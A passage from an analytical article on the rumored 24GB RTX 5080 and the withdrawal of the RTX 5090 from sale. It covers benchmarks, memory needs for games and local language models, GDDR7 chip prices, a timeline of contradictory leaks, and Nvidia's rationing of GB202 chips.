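Wccftech predicted, without testing the unreleased card, that 24GB would help games mainly at 4K and 8K. This fits the way VRAM works, but a game doesn't necessarily need more than 16GB just because it runs at 4K. Wccftech also noted that the RTX 4080 Super was only 1% to 5% faster than the RTX 4080. The Super had more cores but the same amount of memory, so the comparison shows how little a mid-life refresh can improve performance, but not the effect of more VRAM.

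Nvidia has meanwhile been trying to reduce how much memory games need. According to its architecture paper, a new way of storing detailed geometry saves several hundred megabytes in typical scenes, and a new method for drawing hair needs about a fifth of the memory of an older one. These savings are small next to an extra 8GB, and only games that support the new methods benefit.

### What 8GB more does for AI models

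Language models benefit more clearly, because people choose them by whether they fit. Take a model with 32 billion parameters in a 4-bit format. Each parameter takes half a byte, so the parameters alone need

32 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16GB.

That fills the existing RTX 5080. In practice, 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, which add a little to the total, and the card needs room for the display and the model's working memory.

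The working memory grows with the length of the conversation because the model stores numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) it has processed. A model of this size might have 64 layers and store 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each. This is about 262,000 bytes per token, so 8GB would hold roughly 30,000 tokens, the length of a short book. The actual limit would be lower because other data also takes up memory. A 24GB card could still run this model with a long document, while a 16GB card could not hold both the model and its working memory.

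Owners of a 16GB card can leave part of the model in main memory, but the model then runs much more slowly. To produce each token, the card has to read all the parameters of an ordinary language model once, so at 960 GB/s it can produce at most 60 tokens per second from a 16GB model. Suppose that 13GB of the model fits on the card and the other 3GB has to cross the PCI Express link for every token. Reading the first part takes about 14 milliseconds and the second about 48, so the limit falls to 16 tokens per second.

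The 24GB card would not run a model faster than the 16GB card if the model fits on both. It would have the same bandwidth, unless Nvidia also uses faster memory chips, and as far as anyone knows the same cores. With the RTX 5090's bandwidth, the limit for the 32-billion-parameter model would be 112 tokens per second.

At 4 bits per parameter, each gigabyte holds two billion parameters, so going from 16GB to 24GB makes room for 16 billion more. This lets the card run models of around 30 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 35GB, too much for a 24GB card or the RTX 5090.

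## What it would mean for an RTX 5080 to be the flagship

A 24GB RTX 5080 could "replace" the RTX 5090 by becoming the top GeForce card, by serving people who would otherwise have bought an RTX 5090, or by matching its performance. The leaks support only the first of these. According to the factory notice that Tom's Hardware printed, "the highest-end GeForce graphics card will be the RTX 5080 24GB".

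Journalists also suggested that the card would serve the same buyers as the RTX 5090. Silva wrote that Nvidia seemed to be preparing it to compensate the consumer market for the loss of the RTX 5090. Schilling's headline for *GeForce RTX 5080 mit 24 GB* said, more vaguely, that the new model follows in the RTX 5090's footsteps. Le Comptoir du Hardware more specifically expected the card to replace the 16GB RTX 5080. None of them claimed that it would be as fast as an RTX 5090, but someone who reads only the words "new flagship" could easily assume so.

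### The performance gap

The RTX 5080 has 49% of the RTX 5090's cores, 54% of its bandwidth and 50% of its VRAM. Increasing the VRAM to 24GB would raise that last figure to 75% and leave the other two unchanged.

The RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 differ less in frame rate than in hardware. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Review* compared them at launch in twelve games, including Alan Wake 2, Cyberpunk 2077, Forza Horizon 5, Starfield and Total War: Warhammer III. At 4K (3,840 by 2,160 pixels), the RTX 5080 was 34% slower on average, which makes the RTX 5090 about 52% faster. At 1440p, which has fewer than half as many pixels, the RTX 5080 was 30% slower.

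Tom's Hardware's *The GPU benchmarks hierarchy 2026* (2026) has newer results with more mature drivers. In eleven games with conventional rendering, the RTX 5090 averaged 110.8 frames per second at 4K and the RTX 5080 averaged 77.4, a lead of 43%. In eight tests with ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light and takes much more computation, the averages were 64.1 and 42.1, a lead of 52%. All the tests ran at native resolution, without upscaling software.

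On paper, the RTX 5090 should lead by more. It has 86% more computing power, calculated as cores times clock speed, and 87% more bandwidth. Tom's Hardware notes that GB202 is hard to keep fully busy with conventional rendering below 4K. The results are consistent with this, as the lead shrinks to 30% at 1440p and 22% at 1080p, where the CPU more often limits performance.

More VRAM would not close this gap, because a lack of VRAM does not cause it. Tom's Hardware tested sixteen games with conventional rendering for its launch review, and even The Last of Us Part I, which uses a lot of VRAM, generally ran fine on 16GB cards. The 16GB RTX 5080 is also 46% faster at 4K than the 24GB RTX 3090 in the 2026 tests.

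A faster version with higher power and quicker memory would have helped a little. In 2025, TweakTown's *Here's the full leaked details on RTX 5080 SUPER* relayed a leaker's estimate that the RTX 5080 Super would be 9% to 16% faster than the RTX 5080. A 16% gain over the RTX 5080's 2026 results would give the card an average of about 90 frames per second at 4K. The RTX 5090 would still be 23% faster, and the new flagship would be level with the RTX 4090, a 2022 card that averages 89.1.

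### Earlier flagships

A 24GB flagship would not have been new, since the RTX 3090 had 24GB in 2020 and the RTX 4090 had the same amount in 2022. But both of those cards used the largest gaming chip of their generation, whereas the 24GB RTX 5080 would have used the second largest. Nvidia's 80-class cards (those with model numbers ending in 80) have also fallen further behind the top card with each recent generation. The last column below compares average frame rates across the eleven conventionally rendered games that Tom's Hardware tested.

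| Launch | Top card | 80-class card | Share of the top card's cores | Top card's lead at 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RTX 3090 | RTX 3080 | 83% | 21% |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | RTX 4080 | 59% | 32% |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 | RTX 5080 | 49% | 43% |

The original RTX 3080 has only 10GB of VRAM, which may hold it back in some of these games, so the 21% is if anything too high. Burke, Clayton and Thang (2025), in *We test the RTX 5080's thermals, frequency, gaming benchmarks*, found the same trend for the last two generations. In Resident Evil 4 at 4K, for example, the RTX 4090 led the RTX 4080 by 47%, while the RTX 5090 led the RTX 5080 by 69%. They thought the difference in specifications was probably the largest ever between Nvidia's top two cards at launch.

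80-class cards have led the GeForce range at launch before, including the GTX 980 in 2014 and the GTX 1080 in 2016. But each led because Nvidia had not yet released that generation's larger chip for gaming, and a faster Ti version followed within a year. The GTX 1080 was also faster than any earlier GeForce card with a single processor. The RTX 5080 was slower at launch than the previous generation's RTX 4090, by 15% at 4K in KitGuru's tests.

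The October rumor described the reverse of those cases, with Nvidia withdrawing the top card in the middle of a generation and no successor on sale. The fastest new GeForce card in early 2027 would probably have been no faster than the fastest one in late 2022. Makers often run down stocks of an old flagship shortly before a new one arrives, but the GeForce range has no obvious precedent for removing the flagship and promoting the card below. Silva asked whether there would be an RTX 6090 or whether Nvidia would start to cap its gaming range. A single withdrawal during a shortage would not have been enough evidence to tell, and Nvidia has denied that it stopped making the RTX 5090.

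The word "flagship" is a poor guide to a card's hardware. In laptops, for example, Nvidia sells its 24GB card as an RTX 5090, though it is apparently built on the GB203 chip.

### Who would lose the most

People who play at 4K with ray tracing would lose the most. The RTX 5090 is the only card that averages more than 60 frames per second in Tom's Hardware's ray tracing tests at that resolution. An RTX 5080 owner can get a similar frame rate by turning down some settings or by upscaling, in which the card draws a smaller image and software enlarges it. At 1440p the loss would be small for most people, since the RTX 5080 averages 128 frames per second with conventional rendering.

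For people who make 3D graphics or video, the effect of having the RTX 5080 as the flagship would depend on the project. In one professional test at launch, Tom's Hardware found the RTX 5080 only about 5% faster than the RTX 4080 Super, while the RTX 5090 beat the RTX 4090 by 35%. The results seemed to depend more on computing power than on memory bandwidth. A 24GB RTX 5080 would help with projects too large for 16GB, but not with those that need between 24GB and 32GB.

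People who run AI models at home would lose speed and some capacity. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Founders Edition Review With Copious Benchmarks* tested text generation with four models of up to 13 billion parameters. The RTX 5080 was about 20% faster than the RTX 4080 but slower than the RTX 4090.

However, they can split a model across two cards, whereas games no longer support more than one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 Founders Edition review* (2025) pointed out that two RTX 5080s nominally cost the same as one RTX 5090 and provide plenty of computing power. Two 24GB cards would have 48GB in total, enough for a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters, which is too large for an RTX 5090. For this group, a 24GB RTX 5080 at a reasonable price might have been a better product than the card it displaced.

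### What they could buy instead

The table lists the main alternatives, with launch prices and average frame rates at 4K from Tom's Hardware's 2026 tests.

| Card | VRAM | Launch price | Conventional rendering | Ray tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32GB | $1,999 | 110.8 | 64.1 |
| RTX 4090 | 24GB | $1,599 | 89.1 | 52.2 |
| RTX 5080 | 16GB | $999 | 77.4 | 42.1 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16GB | $749 | 68.6 | 36.7 |
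| AMD RX 9070 XT | 16GB | $599 | 65.8 | 30.1 |
| RTX 3090 | 24GB | $1,499 | 53.1 | 26.3 |

By late 2026, launch prices were a poor guide to what people paid. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found at the end of October that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. According to Tom's Hardware's *$4,429 order for a ROG Astral RTX 5090 cancelled by Nvidia*, a buyer ordered an Asus RTX 5090 for $4,429 in August, but Nvidia's marketplace cancelled the order over a $500 price increase. By October the card cost more than $6,000.

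The 16GB RTX 5080 was becoming scarce too. CriticalPixel's *RTX 5080 Vanishes From Nvidia's Store as Prices Hit $2,000* (2026) relayed a report by the games site IGN that the card had disappeared from Nvidia's shop. Nvidia said it was still available but supply was constrained, much as it had said of the RTX 5090 two weeks earlier. Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, expected increases of up to $500 across the range in November. Another rumor in TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor suggests RTX 5070 Ti could end up* put the RTX 5080 at $3,000 and the RTX 5070 Ti at $2,000. These were forecasts, but shops were already charging $2,000 for the RTX 5080. An RTX 5090 costs twice as much as an RTX 5080 at list price, and in October it cost about three times as much, so for many buyers the RTX 5080 was already the best card they could afford.

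AMD's best current card, the RX 9070 XT, is 15% slower than the RTX 5080 at 4K with conventional rendering and nearly 30% slower with ray tracing. It is the obvious choice for players who don't care much about ray tracing, but not for those who want more than 16GB of VRAM. It was also unlikely to stay cheap. Funk (2026) warned of another price increase in November in *AMD Radeon GPU Prices May Spike Again Next Month*, and TechSpot found that Radeon prices were catching up with Nvidia's. AMD's older RX 7900 XTX has 24GB and came within 8% of the RTX 5080 at 4K in KitGuru's launch tests, but KitGuru was already finding it hard to buy new in January 2025.

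A used RTX 4090 is the closest substitute for the card in the rumor. It has the same 24GB of memory, slightly more bandwidth than the RTX 5080 and a 15% higher frame rate at 4K, though it draws up to 450 watts and lacks some newer features, including hardware support for 4-bit AI calculations. The RTX 3090 is much slower in games but has 936 GB/s of bandwidth, almost as much as the RTX 5080, so it can generate text from a large model at close to the same speed. Used 24GB cards have probably risen in price along with new cards, because sellers can see what new ones cost and the cards suit AI models. A used card may also have spent years under heavy load and have no warranty left.

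### One product or two

The 24GB RTX 5080 and the RTX 5080 Super were probably the same product. Washington (2025), in *RTX 5080 Super/Ti with 24 GB VRAM to arrive*, shows that the name was already uncertain in May 2025. That autumn, PCGamesN's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti GPUs will be scrapped* (2025) relayed a rumor that Nvidia would end the 16GB RTX 5080 in October 2025 to make way for the Super cards. The factory notice a year later described the same exchange without the word "Super". (The 2025 rumor was wrong about the date, since Nvidia was still selling the 16GB card a year later.)

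News sites then used the names RTX 5080 and RTX 5080 Super for one plan. In early November 2026, TechRadar's *The 'probability is extremely high' that Nvidia's rumored RTX 5080 Super* reported that the Super, a 24GB card rumored for January 2027, had been delayed. A week later, Lilly wrote about a refreshed 24GB RTX 5080 with the same launch month and treated it as part of the Super rumors. Two 24GB cards with the same chip, due in the same month, would make little sense. It is less clear whether the card would have kept the faster memory and higher power limit described in the 2025 leaks.

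The name matters because buyers use it to judge the price. If Nvidia had kept the name RTX 5080, buyers would have compared the card with the $999 list price of the 16GB version. Under a new name, Nvidia could more easily have set a new price. TweakTown's leak put the Super at $999 to $1,199, but that was in 2025, before the worst of the memory shortage. A Super name does not always mean a higher price. For example, the RTX 4080 Super launched at $999, $200 less than the RTX 4080.

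Nvidia has had trouble before with two versions of a card that share a name. In 2022 it announced a 12GB RTX 4080 at $899 alongside the 16GB one, although the two had different chips. After complaints, it withdrew the 12GB card and released the same hardware as the RTX 4070 Ti. The old price was hard to defend under the new name, and Nvidia lowered it to $799.

The card's rank would also have affected its price. With an RTX 5090 on sale at $1,999, Nvidia could hardly charge that much for an RTX 5080. Without one, only competition would limit the price, and AMD had nothing as fast. A reader's comment on TechSpot's *Nvidia's RTX 5080 is Actually an RTX 5070* gives an example of competition lowering a price. Nvidia launched the GTX 280 at $650 in 2008, AMD answered within weeks with a somewhat slower card at $300, and within three months the GTX 280 cost $400.

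### How players reacted

TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super GPU is canned, rumor claims* described players' frustration with Nvidia as boiling over, and a later TechRadar headline quoted one player as saying, "They don't want to sell you powerful cards, it's that simple". This was in November, after the reported cancellation, so players were angry about losing the 24GB card, not about its promotion to flagship. A few quoted comments don't show what most players thought.

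The suspicion behind the complaint predates the shortage. In January 2025, a reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's launch review guessed that Nvidia had made the RTX 5080 disappointing to push buyers toward the RTX 5090. If that had been the plan, withdrawing the RTX 5090 would have defeated it.

A cheaper top card with 24GB could also be welcome. Few players intended to spend $2,000 on a graphics card, let alone $6,000. Windows Central's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 review* called the 16GB version the realistic choice for enthusiasts, and another 8GB would have made it last longer as games need more memory. A card that averages 77 frames per second at 4K without upscaling is fast enough for most people.

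This is a good argument for making a 24GB RTX 5080, but it doesn't justify removing the RTX 5090. Players could have bought the cheaper card even if Nvidia had kept selling the RTX 5090, unless ending the RTX 5090 freed parts or money that made the cheaper card possible. The argument also depends on the new card being affordable, when the 16GB version already cost twice its list price. And players who didn't need the extra memory could have bought the RTX 5070 Ti, which was only about 11% slower at 4K.

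## The price of 3GB memory chips and the reported cancellation

*NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Have Reportedly Arrived At AIBs* (Khan, 2026) gave July 2026 prices of $60 to $70 for a 3GB GDDR7 chip and $20 for a 2GB one. The 24GB RTX 5080 and the 16GB card each need eight chips, so memory for the 24GB card would have cost $320 to $400 more.

| | 16GB card | 24GB card |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | eight of 2GB | eight of 3GB |
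| Price per chip | $20 | $60 to $70 |
| Price of all eight | $160 | $480 to $560 |
| Price per gigabyte | $10 | $20 to $23 |

The larger chip costs at least three times as much but holds only 50% more. The upgrade costs $40 to $50 for each of the eight gigabytes it adds.

The difference is 32% to 40% of the RTX 5080's $999 list price, before any margin. If the board partner, the distributor and the shop together added 25%, the list price would have to rise by $400 to $500, to about $1,400 or $1,500. A leak in 2025 put the RTX 5080 Super at $999 to $1,199. Even the top of that range is only $200 above the RTX 5080's list price, which would cover the extra memory only if a 3GB chip cost $45 or less.

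The extra cost looks smaller next to what shops were charging by the autumn. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, put the 16GB card at twice its list price on 29 October. Another $400 to $500 would raise that price by 20% to 25% for 50% more VRAM, and some people who run AI models at home would probably have paid it. In the comments on Tom's Hardware's July article about the Super cards, one reader thought buyers would accept a $500 premium, and another predicted prices of $3,000 and up.

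The second reader's guess was close to a later rumor. TecStudio's *Rumor aponta cancelamento da GeForce RTX 5080 de 24 GB* (2026), a Brazilian article, mentions estimates of $2,999 or £2,250 for the 24GB card, well above the RTX 5090's launch price. But memory at July prices explains less than half of the $1,000 gap between that estimate and a $2,000 RTX 5080. A 3GB chip would have to cost about $145 to explain all of it. Either the chips had become far more expensive since July, or the estimate included a large margin, or someone guessed.

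All the July chip prices, including those reported by Khan and TweakTown, come from VideoCardz, which relied on unnamed sources. Memory in general was still getting much more expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, published on 11 November, gives estimates from the research firm Counterpoint for DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes GDDR7. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%, so the average price was about 4.5 times its level a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). GDDR7 is a small part of that market, so the estimate shows the direction of prices but not what a 3GB chip cost in November.

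It is also unclear whether Nvidia or its board partners would have paid for the chips initially. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia used to supply its partners with memory along with the processors, but stopped in late 2025, so they had to find their own. If Nvidia then held the partners close to its target price, they would lose money on every 24GB card and might not build any. In October 2026, however, Der8auer's contacts said that the RTX 5090 kit they could no longer order still included 32GB of GDDR7. Nvidia may supply memory for only some models, or it may have changed its policy again.

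### Why the larger chip costs more per gigabyte

The amount of silicon in a 3GB chip does not explain its price. A 3GB chip has 50% more memory cells than a 2GB chip and takes up roughly 50% more of a wafer, so on that basis a gigabyte should cost about the same in either size. Larger chips are somewhat more likely to have flaws, and newer ones usually cost more to make at first. These effects could raise the price per gigabyte but are unlikely to double it.

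Supply and competing demand are better explanations. Only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make these chips. Wccftech's *Micron Confirms 24Gb GDDR7 Modules With 36 Gbps Speeds* dates Samsung's mass production to November 2025. (Chip makers count in gigabits, so they call a 3GB chip a 24Gb chip.) That date probably refers to larger volumes or a newer version, since laptops with 3GB chips were on sale earlier that year. Micron came last, and TrendForce's *Micron Enters 3GB GDDR7 Race* (2026) covered the first listings of its 3GB chips in April.

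Micron's 3GB chips would have been fast enough for a 24GB RTX 5080, though its rivals make faster ones. The 16GB card's memory runs at 30 gigabits per second per line, and Micron lists a 3GB chip rated for 32. Tom's Hardware predicted in *Micron joins the 3GB GDDR7 party, introduces 36 Gbps modules for GPUs* that a third manufacturer would greatly help Nvidia, which was already buying from the other two. But three months after Micron's listings appeared, 3GB chips still cost three times as much as 2GB ones.

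Demand from other products may partly explain the high price of 3GB chips. According to KitGuru, the chips go mainly into the laptop RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000. One RTX PRO 6000 has 96GB of VRAM and uses 32 of them, enough for four 24GB RTX 5080s. Businesses that buy the RTX PRO 6000 for AI work can absorb a high memory price more easily than someone building a gaming PC, so chip makers have little reason to charge less for memory used in gaming cards.

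In September, Micron reportedly stopped making both versions of its 2GB chip, only months after increasing production (Murtaza, 2026, *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7*). The claim came from UNIKO's Hardware, the leaker who had reported the end of the Super series a year earlier. This time, outsiders could check part of it. Rudy (2026), in *Micron wstrzymuje produkcję 2-gigabajtowych modułów VRAM*, noted that the chip's page in Micron's public catalog no longer showed any specifications, but thought Micron's reasons were unclear. Uko (2026), in *Micron discontinues 2GB GDDR7 chips for gaming GPUs*, described a move toward higher-margin 3GB chips for AI processors.

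Micron's decision should narrow the price gap, partly by making the 16GB card more expensive to build. If the 2GB chip rose to $30 and the 3GB chip stayed at $65, for example, the extra memory would cost $280. Scarcer 2GB chips would also have given Nvidia a reason to retire the 16GB card in October, as the factory notice claimed. But Uko's article describes Samsung and SK hynix as the leaders in 2GB chips, so Nvidia still had a supply after Micron's exit.

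### A year of contradictory reports

Between November 2025 and November 2026, news sites reported that the 24GB card was cancelled, delayed, finished, about to launch, and cancelled again. The table gives the earliest identifiable source for each claim. The sources are UNIKO's Hardware, the October leaker, Board Channels, VideoCardz, its rival Wccftech, and The Information, an American business news site.

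| Date | Claim | Earliest identifiable source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Nvidia has cancelled the Super series | UNIKO's Hardware |
| Early 2026 | Nvidia has delayed the series indefinitely | Board Channels |
| Early 2026 | Managers decided in December not to release it on schedule | The Information |
| July 2026 | A board partner has the cards but may not sell them | VideoCardz |
| 10 October 2026 | A 24GB RTX 5080 will be the top GeForce card | @hongxing2020 |
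| 30 October 2026 | It will replace the 16GB card in January 2027 | an affiliate of Board Channels |
| 2 November 2026 | Board partners have no design kits for it | Wccftech |
| 11 November 2026 | Nvidia has cancelled it and will keep the 16GB card | Board Channels |

The idea of a 24GB RTX 5080 is about as old as the card. In 2025 TechPowerUp reported that the board partner MSI had listed the card with 24GB in two places, on the box of one RTX 5080 model and in the list of graphics cards that work with one of its motherboards. TechPowerUp offered the possible explanation that Nvidia had first planned the card with 3GB chips, told its partners so, and then changed the specification before launch. Both examples come from MSI, so a single mistake there could also explain them.

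The best-supported entry in the table is the decision not to launch the Super cards at CES in January 2026. The Verge's *Nvidia’s RTX 50-series Super refresh is delayed* summarizes The Information's account that Nvidia's managers prioritized AI chips because memory was limited, and also cut production of the existing RTX 50 cards. Club386's *Nvidia indefinitely delays GeForce RTX 50 Super series release, according to rumours* relays Board Channels' account that Nvidia briefed its partners before the show. The Information appears to have had its own sources, and the two accounts agree on the timing and the result.

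They differ somewhat on the reasons. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 “SUPER” GPU Delay Linked To 3 Factors*, lists demand from AI, the rising cost of memory and a lack of competition from AMD, and credits Board Channels and another site, Gazlog. With no faster AMD card to compete against, Nvidia could leave its range unchanged and lose few sales. The lack of competition would still be a reason for delay if memory prices fell.

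In July the card seemed close to release again. VideoCardz's source described four finished products: the RTX 5080 Super, 5070 Ti Super, 5070 Super and a 9GB version of the cheaper RTX 5050. All four were waiting for a decision about 3GB chip prices. Khan thought the price had probably already led Nvidia to cancel the 9GB card, which would explain why it had brought back the RTX 3060 12GB for budget buyers. Around the same time, the power supply maker Seasonic added the three Super cards to its online calculator, as Lilly (2026) recalled in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock*. This is weak evidence, because Seasonic could have copied the names and power figures from the rumors.

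### From a January launch to a cancellation

At the end of October, that month's notice seemed to be coming true. In *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 24GB May Replace 16GB Card Right After Christmas*, Lilly (2026) wrote on 30 October that the 24GB card would arrive in January 2027, in time for the next CES. Nvidia would phase out the 16GB RTX 5080 and the RTX 5090 D v2 in China over the following months.

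WinFuture's *Nach RTX 5090* (2026) reported on 1 November that the 16GB card had also disappeared from Nvidia's American shop. This adds little to the case for a 24GB card, because the short supply that Nvidia described would explain the removal just as well as a clearance of the old model ahead of a January launch.

The next report, on 2 November, made a January launch look unlikely. According to Lilly, Nvidia had still not given its partners the design materials needed to develop their own versions. TweakPC's *NVIDIA lässt Boardpartner warten und gefährdet RTX-5080-Start mit 24 GB?* (2026) described several partners still waiting for design kits. The headlines overstated the change, since the report of 21 October had already mentioned that the development material was missing and that Nvidia had promised it orally.

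According to an 11 November post on Board Channels, relayed by TecStudio, Nvidia had privately told its partners that there would be no January launch because 3GB GDDR7 chips cost too much for the project to be viable. The post gave no new date. Lilly added the same day that Nvidia was "reactivating" the 16GB model, and Schilling, in *Ein Hin und Her* (roughly, "back and forth"), reported that it would stay. The end of the 16GB RTX 5080 was the one remaining claim in the October notice that Nvidia had not denied. If these reports are right, that claim was also wrong, or at least out of date within five weeks.

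The number of articles about the cancellation is a poor guide to how likely it is. TecStudio says it relied on Club386, which relied on VideoCardz, which found the post on Board Channels. Lilly also traces the January launch rumor to an affiliate of Board Channels. Both rumors may therefore have come from the same small group of people in the Chinese card trade, so anyone who dismisses the forum's report of the cancellation has little reason to believe in the January launch either.

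### Finished cards in July, missing kits in November

The two reports seem to conflict, since a board partner that had finished cards in July should not have been waiting for design kits in November, but several explanations could reconcile them.

The July report may have been about processors rather than finished cards, since "GPU" can mean either. Tom's Hardware first wrote that a partner had RTX 50 Super "GPUs on hand", but later in the same article wrote that the "dies", or bare processors, might be in partners' hands. Khan wrote explicitly of cards, but was retelling the same VideoCardz report. Khan's table of specifications lists a separate version of the processor for the Super, GB203-450, where the ordinary RTX 5080 has GB203-400. A partner could have had these Super processors without having any finished cards to sell.

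Both reports could also be true if they describe different companies. VideoCardz's source mentioned at least one partner, while TweakPC reported that several were still waiting. Nvidia may have sent early samples to one manufacturer and nothing to the others, although four months is a long time to leave them without the materials.

Or Nvidia may have changed the product in between. If it dropped the 415-watt Super for a plain RTX 5080 with larger memory chips, a partner's July samples would have been obsolete and everyone would have needed new documents. But missing kits would have mattered less for such a simple card than for the Super.

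The first explanation needs the fewest assumptions, because the July articles used the word "GPU" loosely. If it is right, the card was less far along in July than the headlines implied. The processor is the same design as in the existing card, so Nvidia could have had it ready without ever committing to the memory.

### What the cancellation covers

The November articles describe the reported cancellation differently. TecStudio says the plan to launch in January has ended but that Nvidia might return to the project. Lilly wrote that Nvidia had scrapped the idea altogether. Giannotti (2026), in *Nvidia teria engavetado RTX 5080 de 24 GB por custo alto*, used the Portuguese verb *engavetar*, which means to put something away in a drawer. None of them had an official statement to rely on.

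TecStudio's narrower wording is safer because the post, as relayed, is about one launch date and gives a reason that could change. There is also a precedent from earlier in the year, when Board Channels reported an indefinite delay and TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 50 SUPER Series 'delayed indefinitely' as NVIDIA informs its partners* treated the phrase as a company's way of announcing a cancellation. A few months later, the Super cards were back in the news, supposedly complete.

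The cancellation probably applies outside China too, because the stated reason was the price of 3GB chips, which Samsung, SK hynix and Micron sell worldwide. A chip that is too expensive for a card sold in China is also too expensive for the same card elsewhere. The cancellation could still be limited to China, since Board Channels is a Chinese forum and Lilly's October article tied the phase-out of the 16GB card to that market.

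A bigger difficulty is that Nvidia would already have known the price of 3GB chips. VideoCardz reported in July that they cost three times as much as 2GB chips and that the Super cards were on hold for that reason. If the October plan was real, Nvidia made it despite those prices, and something must have changed within a month. Prices may have risen further, or Nvidia may have been counting on a cheaper supply, perhaps from Micron, that did not arrive. It is at least as likely that the plan was never firm, since Nvidia could easily make or drop an oral promise to partners that came without a design kit.

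So far, the reports of delays and cancellations have been more accurate than the rumors of a 2026 launch, which have been wrong about every date. SK hynix expects 2027 to be the worst year of the memory shortage, according to Tom's Hardware, so a fall in prices is unlikely to revive the card soon. Competition from AMD might revive it. Club386 also mentioned rumors of a new AMD desktop card in 2027, and if that card were faster than the 16GB RTX 5080, Nvidia would have a reason to pay for the extra memory.

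## What the episode shows about rationing memory and silicon

When a part is scarce, a company can raise its price until enough buyers drop out, or ration it by deciding which products get it. Either can lead to high shop prices. But if Nvidia had only raised the price of the RTX 5090 kit, card makers could still have bought kits by paying more. Hartung's contacts said in October that Nvidia would not take orders for the kit at all, which looks like rationing.

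Much of the coverage of the RTX 5090 relied on an argument about rationing that few articles spelled out:

1. GB202 chips and GDDR7 memory are scarce.
2. The same parts earn more in an RTX PRO card than in a GeForce card.
3. Nvidia gives scarce parts to the products that earn the most from them.
4. Gaming cards therefore get fewer parts than they otherwise would.

### How scarce the parts are

Nvidia has confirmed much of the first premise. On the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, finance chief Colette Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said the AI buildout was a large part of the cause. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until Nvidia's fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028. Customer demand was high enough to support much faster growth than the roughly 70% Nvidia expected to deliver that year. Fortune (2026) quoted chief executive Jensen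 Huang as saying that the company's entire supply chain was challenged. Fisher used milder language in October, when he described the supply of gaming cards as tight.

The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in early December. Nvidia has also been reserving supply. Its commitments stood at $95 billion in January 2026, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, shows them rising from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter.

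None of these figures is specifically about GB202 or GDDR7. Nvidia's main data center processors use HBM (high-bandwidth memory) instead of GDDR7, in stacks of chips mounted beside the processor. The three makers of GDDR7 also make HBM and can shift factory capacity between the two over time, so high demand for HBM can make GDDR7 scarce. But Nvidia cannot use GDDR7 from gaming cards in place of HBM.

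The evidence on GB202 is thinner. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* summarizes a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, whose sources at server manufacturers said new orders of the B300, a data center processor, take 26 to 40 weeks, and RTX PRO cards take even longer. So something in the RTX PRO cards is in short supply, but it could be the memory, in which case taking GB202 chips from the RTX 5090 would not shorten the wait.

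### What a GB202 chip earns in each card

Nvidia does not publish its price for a GB202 chip, so outsiders have to compare the prices of finished cards. In early December, *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* (Faisal, 2026) mentioned an American listing for an RTX 5090 at more than $6,200. American dealers listed the RTX PRO 6000 at around $8,500 when it came out in 2025, and its price has probably risen since.

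Each card uses one GB202 chip, so the card's price is also the revenue per GB202. The memory costs below use the July prices of $20 for a 2GB memory chip and $60 to $70 for a 3GB one, and assume that the RTX PRO 6000 has 32 of the 3GB chips.

| | RTX 5090 at list price | RTX 5090 at $6,200 | RTX PRO 6000 at $8,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per GB202 chip | $1,999 | $6,200 | $8,500 |
| VRAM | 32GB | 32GB | 96GB |
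| Revenue per gigabyte | $62 | $194 | $89 |
| Cost of the memory | $320 | $320 | $1,920 to $2,240 |
| Left per GB202 chip after memory | $1,679 | $5,880 | $6,260 to $6,580 |

The second premise easily holds at list prices, since the RTX PRO 6000 brings in more than four times as much revenue per chip and about 40% more per gigabyte of memory.

At the prices people were paying, the premise is much weaker. After the cost of memory, the RTX PRO 6000's lead per chip shrinks to about a tenth, and the RTX 5090 earns more than twice as much per gigabyte. Because the professional card has three times the memory, the RTX 5090 earns more per gigabyte whenever it sells for more than a third of the professional card's price, or about $2,830 here. If the RTX PRO 6000 had also doubled in price, to $17,000, it would be far ahead per chip but still slightly behind per gigabyte.

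Nvidia does not necessarily receive the $6,200, however. If it bases the price of the kit on the $1,999 list price, most of the difference goes to board partners, distributors and shops, and Nvidia's own choice is closer to a comparison of the first and third columns. It could charge more for the kit, but few gamers will pay $6,000 for a graphics card, and the price would fall if many more cards were available. Businesses that already wait months for an RTX PRO card would probably buy many more at the current price. The RTX PRO card is therefore probably still the better use of the next thousand chips, though by a smaller margin than the list prices suggest.

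Some GB202 chips have too few working cores for the RTX PRO 6000, which needs more than the RTX 5090 does. A chip with 22,000 working cores, for example, could go in a 5090 but not in a PRO 6000. Nvidia could use such chips in gaming cards without making fewer RTX PRO 6000s. In Silva's account of the leak, Nvidia would also use GB202 in the RTX PRO 5500 and 5000, which rank below the 6000 and could presumably take the more flawed chips. Those cards sell for less than the 6000, so Nvidia would gain less by moving a flawed chip to them from gaming.

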